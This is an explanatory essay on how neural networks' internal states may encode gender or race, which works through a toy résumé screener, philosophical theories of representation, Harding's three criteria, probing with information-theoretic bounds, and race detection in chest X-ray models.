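# Whether an AI system's internal states represent gender or race, and whether they influence its outputs

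## What an internal state is and what is being asked of it

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to read X-rays. Between its input and its output, a network computes long lists of numbers, called its *internal states* or *activations*. Researchers can often predict a person's gender or race from these numbers, sometimes even when nobody explicitly gave the network that information. Gender and race are *protected attributes*, meaning that law or morality restricts basing decisions on them. People therefore want to know whether a network represents a person's gender or race, roughly as a map represents a river, and whether gender or race affected its output. Machine-learning researchers, philosophers of cognitive science and lawyers have each worked on parts of this, but they use the same words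 in different ways.

### From input to output

A network handles only numbers, so the input has to become numbers first. An X-ray becomes a grid of brightness values. A résumé becomes a sequence of word pieces, each with its own list of numbers. The network then processes these numbers through a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and puts the total through a fixed curve. In symbols, unit *j* computes x_j = Σ w_ji·y_i and passes on y_j = f(x_j), where the y_i are the numbers it receives and f is the curve. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer's outputs are the answer, which may be the probability of a disease, a score for a candidate or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next word.

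An internal state is the list of numbers at any layer of the model. In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers share a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer reads this total and adds its result to it, while components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A first name at the top of a résumé can therefore affect the numbers at the résumé's last word, where the model's answer begins.

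Nobody decides in advance what these numbers will stand for. Engineers choose the layout, collect examples with the right answers and define a measure of error. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, pointed out that the task specifies the desired output but not the states of the units in the middle. Barez and colleagues write of present-day systems that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer of a network that classifies images typically learns to detect edges, the second learns to detect small arrangements of edges, and the third learns to detect parts of familiar objects, although no engineer designed the layers to do this.

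The 1986 paper already describes a network that learned a demographic distinction nobody gave it. The network learned facts, such as who is whose aunt, about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people, so nothing in it marked nationality. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. Rumelhart and colleagues inspected the weights leading into six units in the second layer. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Nationality would help because the answer to a question about an English person is always an English person. But "nationality" was the researchers' name for what the unit did. Likewise, if a state in a résumé network follows gender, somebody has to find that state, and the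 label they give it is a hypothesis.

### Directions

A state made of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A state made of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry holds. A *direction* is a line through that space along which some property appears to vary. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) define a direction as a linear combination, or weighted sum, of the units in a layer. The *projection* of a state *h* onto a direction φ is how far the state lies along that direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results: φ·h = Σ φ_i·h_i. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single state as a point that lies at different distances along thousands of directions at once.

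Gender was one of the earliest examples of a property represented as a direction. Language models assign each word a list of numbers, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives a gender direction. Adding that difference to the list for "king" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Researchers study directions rather than single units mainly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that represented more properties in a layer than it had units, using directions almost at right angles to one another.

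Researchers have not settled how far this picture holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word lists gave the correct answer to 75% of analogies of the king-and-queen type on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Some properties do not lie along a line. Certain language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The result also depends on which property the researcher tests for. The states of a network trained on games of Othello were organized by current player versus opponent rather than black versus white. Straight-line predictors told the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy, but black pieces from white with only 62 to 75%.

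Lee and colleagues warn that properties with the same name may differ between studies, so the "gender direction" in one paper may not be the same as in another. For example, one study in the survey turned masculine nouns into feminine ones, while another looked at gender bias in sentences about a nurse.

### A toy résumé screener

Imagine a screener whose last internal state holds just two numbers. The first, h1, follows the candidate's qualifications, from 0 for somebody with nothing the job requires to 1 for somebody with everything. The second, h2, follows the name: it is 1 if the name is typical of one group, call it G, and 0 if not. The screener's output is

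score = a·h1 + b·h2

where *a* and *b* are weights that training has left in place. Take a candidate with h1 = 0.8, and let a = 1. If b = 0, the score is 0.8 whatever the name. If b = −0.3, a name typical of G brings the score down to 0.5. A positive *b* would turn the penalty into a bonus, and real systems can lean either way. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports language models that favoured female and Black candidates in hiring decisions and penalised disabled ones.

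Geometrically, the score is the projection of the state (h1, h2) onto the direction (a, b). When b = 0, that direction is perpendicular to the h2 axis, so moving the state any distance along that axis does not change the score.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides any such system at the state under study into an upstream part, which turns the input into the state, and a downstream part, which turns the state into the output. In the toy example, the upstream part is everything that computes h1 and h2 from the résumé, and the downstream part is just the weighted sum. The same split works for real networks, although their numbers are rarely arranged so neatly and the downstream part may have dozens of layers.

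### Four claims that people run together

Somebody who reports that a network "has picked up on race" might mean any of these:

- An observer can decode the attribute from the state.
- The network uses the information that the state carries about the attribute.
- The state represents the attribute.
- The attribute influenced the output.

**Decoding** depends only on the upstream part. Suppose half the applicants belong to G, and 80% of them have a typical name, as do 10% of the other applicants. An observer who guesses "G" whenever h2 = 1 correctly classifies 40 of every 50 members and 45 of every 50 non-members, which is 85% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This calculation does not use *a* or *b*. In practice researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the state. A probe would do equally well on a screener that penalised the name and on one where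 the name made no difference.

**Use** depends on whether the state affects what happens downstream, which in the toy means whether *b* differs from zero. Decoding and use also differ in practice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on language networks whose states carried grammatical information that their task did not need. They draw a parallel with the human visual system, where researchers can decode an object's category from many areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise. Researchers get evidence of use from an *intervention*, in which they change the state during processing and observe the output.

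**Influence** concerns the whole route from the person to the output, so it can exist even when h2 has no effect on the output. Suppose b = 0 and the upstream part lowers h1 for gaps in employment, which members of G have more often. The lower h1 then reduces their scores. Whether that is an effect of the attribute or only of the gaps is partly a legal question.

A model can also use an internal state without this showing in the results. If the pass mark is 0.4, the candidate above passes with either name. And if members of G are better qualified by an average of 0.21 on the h1 scale, the two groups have equal average scores even though a typical name still lowers a candidate's score by 0.3. (The share of typical names differs by 70 percentage points between the groups, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.) Real models also show a mismatch between states and outputs, whatever the cause. In *Who Do Language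 Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), internal signals that affected hiring rates differed by demographic group even where the models' behaviour did not directly show a difference.

Unlike the other claims, **representation** depends on what h2 stands for. Suppose an applicant from outside G has a name typical of G, so that h2 = 1. The state is wrong about this applicant if h2 stands for membership of G, but right if it stands for having a name typical of G. Neither the 85% accuracy nor any value of *b* shows which of these h2 stands for.

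### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Philosophers call the physical or numerical state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it conveys the *content*. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river's course is the content. In the screener, the proposed vehicle is the number h2, and its possible contents include "this person belongs to G" and "this person has a name typical of G". Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of states across all the inputs in a task, because a single value such as h2 = 1 means little unless we know when the network produces a 0. Only the vehicle enters into the arithmetic, since the downstream part multiplies h2 by *b* and the product is the same whichever content h2 has.

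Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have mostly used one word, "feature", both for parts of a network and for the things in its input that those parts respond to. Williams (2024) collected passages in which the word's meaning shifts within a single paper, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Olah and colleagues describe features as things that weights connect, which makes them parts of the network. Elsewhere in the same work, they describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are things in the photographs. Elhage and colleagues mainly use "feature" for something like the colour red or a dog's snout, but at times they use it for a neuron or a direction, and they concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give.

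Later writers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". In September 2026 Lee and colleagues defined a feature as any concept or relation *in an input* that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. Two months later Barez and colleagues defined it as a geometric structure *in the network* that both predicts a concept and makes a causal difference to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of larger circuits as things that researchers call features.

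The sentence "this model has a race feature" has at least three readings. It may mean that something in the X-rays indicates race and the model responds to it. It may mean that a direction in the model varies with race, whether or not the direction affects what the model does. Or, by Barez and colleagues' definition, it may mean that such a direction also affects what the model does. It is safer to write "property" for what belongs to the person or the input, and "state" or "direction" for what belongs to the network.

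### Two senses of "representation"

The word "representation" has the same problem. In machine learning it commonly means any internal state. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) refers to "layers of activity vectors as representations", a usage that doesn't require anyone to know what the vectors stand for. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) prefers "internal state" as a neutral term for something that may or may not be a representation. On the most permissive view it describes, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

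By that standard, h2 represents membership of G. It also represents the kind of name and anything else correlated with names, such as the language a candidate's parents spoke. The standard doesn't count any case as a misrepresentation. Someone outside G with a name typical of G is just one of the cases that keep the correlation below 100%.

Philosophers of cognitive science set a stricter standard for what counts as a representation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Explaining a model's mistakes requires this sense of the term. In an invented example from Harding, a language model is given a sentence in which a doctor told a patient "she was unwell", and it names the patient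 as the sick one. When "she" is changed to "he", it names the doctor. A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. This explanation is worth giving only if the state could be mistaken about the doctor and the mistake would account for the answer.

Authors do not always make clear which sense of "represent" they mean. Hu and colleagues carefully distinguish decodable information from used information, but they call merely decodable information "represented". A reader who takes that word in the philosophers' sense will mistake a result about decoding for a much stronger one.

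An intermediate position is the pragmatic usage in neuroscience that *Representation biases* (2025) describes. It counts a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. With b = −0.3, h2 arguably passes this test for membership of G. It also passes for the kind of name, so the test doesn't settle whether h2 misrepresents the outsider with the typical name.

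## What philosophers require of a representation

Deciding whether h2 in the toy screener stands for membership of G or for having a name typical of G requires a *theory of content*, an account of what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another. Philosophers developed these theories mostly for human and animal minds. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that scientists studying how a system performs a task often find it useful to suppose that something inside it stands for something outside. A good theory should assign fairly definite contents. It should also allow for error, because people use wrong representations to explain failures, such as missing a train because they misremembered the timetable.

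### Information and causes

On the permissive view, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Fred Dretske proposed a stricter version in 1981. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) summarizes it, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. In the toy screener, 45 of every 100 applicants have h2 = 1, and 40 of those 45 belong to G. That is only 89%, so h2 does not carry the information that an applicant belongs to G. It does carry the information that the applicant's name is typical of G, because h2 is 1 exactly when the name is typical of G.

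A state that guarantees a fact can never be wrong about it, so Dretske required the guarantee only during a learning period. Suppose everyone in the training data with a name typical of G belonged to G. Then h2 could represent membership in G and still be wrong about a later applicant who had such a name but didn't belong to G. But during training h2 would have carried information about the name just as reliably, so its content could be either membership in G or the name.

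Other philosophers require only that the state make the fact more likely. When h2 = 1, the chance that an applicant belongs to G rises from 50% to 89%, so by this standard h2 represents membership in G, along with everything else that correlates with names. If a state represented only what it correlates with most strongly, it would never represent anything about a person. A network computes each state from its input, so the state correlates with the text or pixels at least as closely as with any fact about the person.

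Correlation also does not account for some clear cases of error. Baker and colleagues describe a person who wears glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet their internal states carry as much information about its location as anyone else's.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more possible chance correlations between their activations and a target property. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the similarities that earlier researchers had found between the states of different models disappeared.

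Jerry Fodor started with what he called the crude causal theory, which *Covariance II* sets out. On this theory, a mental symbol stands for the property whose instances reliably cause it. The theory has two problems, because some things that are not cats cause the symbol for cats and some cats do not cause it. The same problems arise with the screener, since 10% of those outside G switch h2 on and 20% of G's members do not.

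Fodor called the problem of false alarms the *disjunction problem*. In an example from Landau and Keren, a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", so it is accurate when the horse triggers it. Likewise, h2 could stand for "member of G, or outsider with a typical name", and then h2 = 1 would never be a mistake.

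Fodor's solution was that errors depend on correct uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule triggers the thought "zebra" only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if nobody ever painted a mule. To apply this to the screener, suppose that all members of G changed their names and outsiders kept theirs. h2 would still respond to the old names. But if h2 stopped responding to those names, it would stop responding to members of G too. The link to membership depends on the link to names and not the other way round, so h2 represents the kind of name. But the link to names depends in turn on a link to certain word pieces, so by the same reasoning h2 represents only those.

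### Functions acquired through selection or training

*Teleosemantic* theories explain a state's content by its function, which *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines as the effect that explains why recent selection favoured a trait. The function of salivary glands is to secrete saliva, because secreting saliva explains why animals with the glands did better. A trait can fail to perform its function, so on these theories a state can misrepresent, which correlation alone does not allow. In Dretske's later work, according to *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a state's content is what it is *supposed* to indicate. A state that is supposed to indicate darkness has the content "it's dark", even when it occurs in daylight. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function failed, though in ways that pointed towards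 a better theory.

Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first teleosemantic theories, distinguished the producer of a representation from its consumer, which is whatever responds to it. *Teleosemantics* applies the distinction to monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the call for a leopard, look up at the call for an eagle, and look down at the call for a snake. Each call stands for the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive.

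Karen Neander looked instead at what produces the state. Toads have a state that fires in response to small, dark, moving objects, and it helped their ancestors catch flies. On Neander's theory, as Goldstein and Levinstein present it, the state represents small, dark, moving objects. On a consumer-based theory, it more plausibly represents food, since snapping at an object helps a toad only if the toad can eat it.

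Goldstein and Levinstein argue that neural networks also acquire functions, because training keeps the weights that reduce error much as natural selection keeps the traits that help an animal reproduce. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, because both processes optimise something and so give a sense in which things can go right or wrong.

If they are correct, what h2 represents depends on how the screener got its weights. Suppose b = −0.3 and engineers trained the screener to reproduce recruiters' past decisions. If the recruiters saw only résumés and marked down names typical of G, training kept the penalty because the names themselves predicted the decisions, and h2 represents the kind of name. If the recruiters instead met every applicant and marked down members of G, whatever their names, the names were useful only as a sign of membership.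 On a consumer-based theory, h2 then represents membership and is wrong about a non-member with a typical name. On Neander's theory, h2 arguably represents the kind of name in both cases, because that is what triggers it. If b = 0, nothing downstream responds to h2, so it has no consumer and, on Millikan's theory, no content.

*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) suggests that neural networks escape the disjunction problem because we know exactly what engineers trained them to do. For example, a network can label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone alters it too slightly for a human to notice. Because the network was trained to classify objects correctly, the label is an error rather than a correct report of "gibbon or doctored panda".

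This works for the label, because the training data gave the right label for each picture. It doesn't work for h2, because the screener's training data contained hiring decisions but no information about who belonged to G. The objective therefore determines when the score is wrong, but not when h2 is.

### Problems with relying on history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. This "Swampman" would behave just like the original, but he would have no evolutionary past, so on classical teleosemantic theories his internal states would represent nothing. Landau and Keren point out that a theory that relies only on evolution will have the same difficulty with language models.

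Counting training as a kind of selection gives trained networks a history, but the puzzle remains. A programmer could type in random weights for the screener and happen to hit on the ones that training produced. The two screeners would give any applicant the same score, yet on this view only the trained one would have states with content. That difference would not matter to an applicant whose score fell by 0.3 because of her name.

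Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics* relies less on the distant past. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks Swampman acquires some once he starts to learn from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. In Harding's summary, a system's *task function* is something it does robustly because selection or learning has stabilised it. A component represents a property if it correlates with the property and the correlation helps explain how the system performs its task function. The correlation must also be exploitable, meaning that it holds across a range of cases and for a single reason, which excludes coincidences.

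Names correlate with membership of G because families often choose names from their own group's traditions. Since the correlation is not a coincidence, it is exploitable, and the next question is whether it helps to explain the screener's success. If the screener learned to reproduce the decisions of recruiters who disfavoured members of G, the correlation between h2 and membership does help to explain that success, so there is a good case that h2 represents membership. If the recruiters reacted only to names, membership adds nothing to the explanation.

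The task function of a language model is harder to identify because, as Harding notes, developers train the model in stages with different objectives. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict words in a huge body of text. In *fine-tuning*, developers adjust it for a particular task or for conversation. A state that follows gender might exist because it helped the model predict whether "he" or "she" came next. When an employer uses the model to rank résumés, it is unclear whether the state is still about pronouns or is now about the applicant's gender. Fine-tuning may have kept the state for a new reason or left it unchanged. Sometimes the model gets no further training and works from instructions and examples in its prompt. Harding thinks it is unclear whether this *in-context learning* counts as a stabilising process.

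Baker and colleagues accept such changes of purpose more readily. They compare the changes to the brain's visual word form area, which may have evolved to represent faces and objects and is now used for reading. Retraining a network can likewise give an old state a new role, and a state may have several roles at once. This seems the better approach for auditing a hiring system, because an auditor needs to know what a state does when the model ranks résumés, whatever it did during pre-training.

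### Roles, structure and Ramsey's job description

*Conceptual-role* theories derive a state's content from its relations to other states. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) applies an undemanding version to neural networks. In this version, a network that can sort cat pictures has the meaning of "cat" only if it also represents some of the relevant inferences, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

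h2 does badly by this standard. All it does is add *b* to the score, and nothing in that role concerns groups or names. A state in a language model might do better if it affected pronouns, titles and words like "aunt" in a coordinated way. Even then, relations inside the network would not connect the state to actual people. Harding describes two proposals for supplying the connection. One adds a separate theory of reference, for instance a causal one. The other lets the roles themselves extend beyond the network into the world.

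*Structural* theories compare representations to maps. The distances between marks on a map mirror the distances between places, and a traveller can use this correspondence. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of language models trained only on text, whose states for colour words partly mirrored people's judgements of which colours are similar. Artiga (2026) defines *structuralism* as the view that states which mirror relations in this way form a distinctive kind of representation, because a system exploits the correspondence to accomplish a task. "Distinctive" here means that the mechanism differs significantly from that of a detector, which only responds to something.

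Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone does not determine what a state represents, because different sets of things can share the same structure. h2 is an extreme case, since it has only two values and its structure therefore matches that of every yes-or-no property.

In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey asked for a "job description" for representations, an account of what a state must do for us to be justified in treating it as one. Responding reliably to something is not enough. Poldrack gives the example of beta cells in the pancreas, which respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons. Few philosophers would accept that these cells, which are just receptors, represent blood sugar in the way that brains represent the contents of thought.

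h2 looks like a receptor too. A certain kind of name switches it on and it changes the score, and one can describe all of this without mentioning that h2 stands for anything.

Poldrack argues that the states of large image-recognition networks meet the job description of a representation. Their layers build complex features out of simple ones, which reflects how objects consist of parts. Poldrack also appeals to *decoupling*, the ability of a representation to do its job when the thing it represents is absent. For example, researchers have stimulated cells in the visual cortex of mice and made them behave as if they saw something that was not there.

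Decoupling alone seems too easy a test. Setting h2 to 1 by hand lowers the score by 0.3 even when no name is present. Similarly, bending the metal strip in an old thermostat can turn on the heating in a warm room. The argument from structure is stronger, but it applies to whole systems of states and gives little support to a claim about one two-valued number.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding does not choose between these theories. She takes conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into experiments that researchers can run on language models. On her proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

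- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state in the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

Harding bases these requirements on what representations are supposed to explain. A state that carries no information about a property cannot help to explain how a system deals with that property. Evidence of use is a first step towards explaining the system's successes, because it supports the claim that the system would have failed without the representation. Misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. Harding considers this especially important for language models, since people usually want to explain a model's mistakes so they can correct them.

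In Harding's example, the language model GPT-3 interprets "she" as the patient and "he" as the doctor. The hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. The information criterion requires that the model's states vary with the gender of the people described across many such sentences. The use criterion requires that the model rely on that information when resolving whom a pronoun refers to.

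Misrepresentation is less straightforward here, because the sentence never gives the doctor's gender. But Harding allows the truth about an input to be a set of probabilities. If the correct probabilities are equal for a man and a woman, a state that marks the doctor as male is wrong because it is too one-sided.

Harding ties the use criterion to a task, which matters in cases of discrimination. Suppose an auditor defines the screener's task as finding people who will do the job well, and members of G do it as well as anyone else. The penalty on h2 then contributes nothing to the task, so the screener does not use the information *to perform the task*, even though h2 lowers people's scores. If the auditor instead defines the task as reproducing the recruiters' biased decisions, the same penalty counts as use. Anyone who applies the criterion to a hiring system should therefore specify the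 task, and should not conclude from a negative result that the state had no effect.

Harding offers the criteria as "building blocks" in a theory of representation rather than as a definition, and expects philosophers with different theories to adapt them. Philosophers disagree, for example, about what counts as an error. A state can mislead the rest of the network because something went wrong in producing it, or because the network met an unusual input. Harding notes that some teleosemantic theorists, including Neander, usually deny that an unusual input leads to misrepresentation. The outsider with a typical name is an unusual input, and the upstream part of the screener processed it as it always does, so on their view h2 does not misrepresent this applicant. Harding adds that language researchers who want to avoid these disputes can, in many experiments, treat the criteria as roughly necessary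 and sufficient.

### Comparisons across fields

Researchers outside philosophy often work with fewer conditions. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed people in the cognitive sciences and concluded that the field uses "representation" in an unclear and confused way. They suggested in a later article that this may be acceptable and may even help different disciplines communicate, and they discuss that article with three of their critics on Brain Inspired's *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains*. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, separates four notions of representation: a person's conscious thoughts, patterns of activity that vary with something of interest, anything that plays the role of standing for something, and a scheme that matches contents to physical configurations.

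In April 2026 Baker and colleagues sorted existing views of what counts as a representation into three levels. At the first, the permissive view, a state only has to carry information. At the second, the information must be useful for some goal or in a format that the system could use. Researchers often test the format by checking whether a linear predictor can extract the information. At the third, the system must use the state. Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, and they don't treat the third as more correct.

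At the second level, a state can be wrong, but whether it is wrong depends on which task the researcher thinks matters. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet, and an area of the brain that responds to faces may respond to the outlet too. If the area's function is to help identify other people, it has misrepresented the outlet, but if researchers assume no such function, it has correctly indicated "a face or something like one". At the third level, researchers start from an actual mistake and look for the state that made the system behave as if something false were true.

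In the screener, h2 represents membership at the first level whatever the value of *b*. At the second level, its format is as simple as possible, but whether the information is useful depends on the goal. At the third level, h2 represents membership only if *b* is non-zero. Even then, according to Baker and colleagues, a causal effect does not by itself show what a state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls the capture of prey, but they still debate what its activity represents.

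### Whether the content is the network's own

A map has content because people made it and agreed how to read it. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* contrasts such public representations with brain states, which get their content from natural relations and functions whether or not anybody interprets them. Philosophers disagree about whether an artificial network is more like a public representation or a brain state.

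Networks are compared to maps partly because people supply the labels. Räz discusses an image network that learned to recognise airfields and hangars and, according to its investigators, also acquired the concept "airplane". But the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. Räz concludes that calling this the concept "airplane" requires human interpretation.

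Another reason is the *symbol grounding problem*, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. This is the problem of explaining how symbols can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. It seems especially serious for language models, because a model trained only on text has never encountered a cat or a job applicant. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. They add that representation need not require a direct cause. A barometer represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading. The objection also has less force against models that process images, because a network that reads X-rays receives input from the patient's body, while a résumé screener depends on what somebody wrote.

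Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models satisfy important conditions from the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories, and that there is strong evidence the models represent the world. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly satisfy some of these conditions. The evidence for language models is stronger because they satisfy the conditions more fully.

*Deflationary* philosophers doubt that there is a deep fact about what a state represents. On Frances Egan's account, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, and researchers add claims about what its states represent as a gloss, for their own explanatory purposes. In the screener, the mathematical description is complete once we know that h2 = 1 changes the score by *b*. An auditor investigating discrimination may find it helpful to gloss h2 as "belongs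 to G", while an engineer tracing a fault may prefer "has a typical name". Richmond, by contrast, defends a realist account of explanations in neuroscience that appeal to representations.

Harding thinks that researchers can use her tests without settling this dispute. She stipulates the task and asks what a state represents relative to it, which she says could be seen as a form of the "representational pragmatism" she associates with Cao. If networks do have content of their own, researchers would still need tests to find out *which* properties they represent. If networks have none, explanations that mention representations would still be useful for predicting and changing what models do, and researchers would need a principled way to identify the states involved. In the doctor example, an engineer who wants to stop the model from treating doctors as men has to find the responsible state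 in either case.

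## Reading race or gender from internal states

The first of Harding's three criteria is that a pattern of activations must carry information about the property in question. Researchers test this by training a probe to predict the property from the activations. Probes are easy to train and often succeed. Since 2021, researchers who study chest X-rays have argued about what that success proves.

### How a probe works

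Researchers begin with examples for which they know the attribute, *Z*, such as X-rays of patients who have reported their race. They run each example through the network without changing its weights, and record the state *h* at the layer they are studying. Then they train the probe to estimate the probability of each value of *Z* from *h*. A *linear* probe, the usual kind, converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the state into a probability.

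Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its *cross-entropy loss*. If the probe gives probability *q* to the true answer, its loss on that example is −log₂ *q* bits. The loss is 0 if the probe gives the true answer a probability of 100%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on examples outside its training set is below a chosen threshold. A probe that had only memorised its training examples would fail this test. Harding also treats success on new examples as a sign that the correlation is more than a coincidence, as Shea's account of representation requires.

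Most X-ray studies report the *area under the curve* (AUC) instead of the loss. For a probe that predicts whether a patient is Black, for example, the AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

### From the loss to mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much the state reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

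I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The *entropy* H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the state. It is 1 bit if half the applicants belong to G. H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty left after someone looks at the state and draws the best possible conclusions from it.

Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a real network, because that would require the true probability of the attribute for every possible state. A probe's predictions are an estimate of those probabilities. On average, its loss equals H(Z|h) plus a penalty for the difference between the estimates and the true probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than H(Z|h), and therefore

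I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

This holds for the expected loss. Researchers approximate it by averaging over a large test set.

In the toy screener, 40 of the 45 applicants with h2 = 1 belong to G, as do 10 of the 55 with h2 = 0. The best possible probe assigns an 89% probability of belonging to G to applicants in the first set and 18% to those in the second. Its loss is 0.60 bits, so h2 carries 0.40 bits of information about membership. A probe that assigns 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.70 bits, which shows only that h2 carries at least 0.30 bits. A probe that assigns 99% and 1% has a loss of 1.01 bits, which doesn't show that h2 carries any information. All three probes use the same state and classify 85% of applicants correctly. A low loss therefore proves that the state carries information about membership, but a high loss may only mean that the probe is poor.

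Harding builds her formal version of the information criterion on this bound. Let D be the set of inputs in a task, and h(D) the set of states the network computes for them. Then h(D) bears information about Z if and only if somebody can find a successful probe from h(D) to Z. A single state does not vary, so it has no mutual information with anything. Harding instead measures its information relative to a particular probe, by the confidence of the probe's prediction, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

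The criterion is easy to meet. An internal state can't contain more information about race than the X-ray. But if the X-ray reveals race, any layer that preserves most of the image will also carry that information, whatever the network's task.

### Controls

Because information is so easy to find, a probe's score means little without something to compare it with. Researchers often shuffle the labels among the examples and train the probe again to see what score chance alone would produce. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a stricter comparison for language models, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising each word's label. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, it may have memorised the real ones too.

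X-ray researchers face a similar problem, because many patients have several X-rays. If one patient's images appear in both the training set and the test set, a probe might get the right answer by matching the test image to that patient's training images. Careful researchers therefore put all of a patient's images in the same set.

Another comparison uses an untrained network, whose weights are still random. If a probe can also read race from this network's states, the information comes from the images and the probe, and training the network on its task was not necessary.

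A third precaution is to limit the probe's size. A large probe is itself a neural network, and it may work out the attribute through computations that the rest of the original network never performs. Harding wants a probe to be a plausible stand-in for how the downstream part of the network could read the state. She suggests that, with some exceptions, the probe should be linear and no smaller probe of the same type should do at least as well.

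### An attribute that the output ignores

Even a perfect probe that passes every control doesn't show whether the system uses the information the probe reads. Suppose every member of G, and nobody else, has a name typical of G. A probe can then read membership from h2 with a loss of 0, and h2 carries the full 1 bit of information about membership. But if *b* = 0, the score is a·h1, so setting h2 to 0 for everyone would not change any score.

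In this example an engineer could easily see that the output does not depend on h2, but real networks mix information across numbers more. Suppose the screener stores the same information as x1 = h1 + h2 and x2 = h1 − h2. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the score is h1, which equals (x1 + x2)/2. Membership of G is h2, which equals (x1 − x2)/2. The score now depends on both of the numbers that reveal membership, but not on membership itself, because h2 cancels when x1 and x2 are added. So an engineer who found that the output depends on the same numbers as a successful probe still would not know whether the output depends on the attribute.

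### Race in chest X-rays

Concern about race in X-ray models began with evidence that their error rates differed between groups of patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that disease classifiers consistently missed more illness in under-served groups. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so it was unclear how a network given only the image could perform differently across racial groups.

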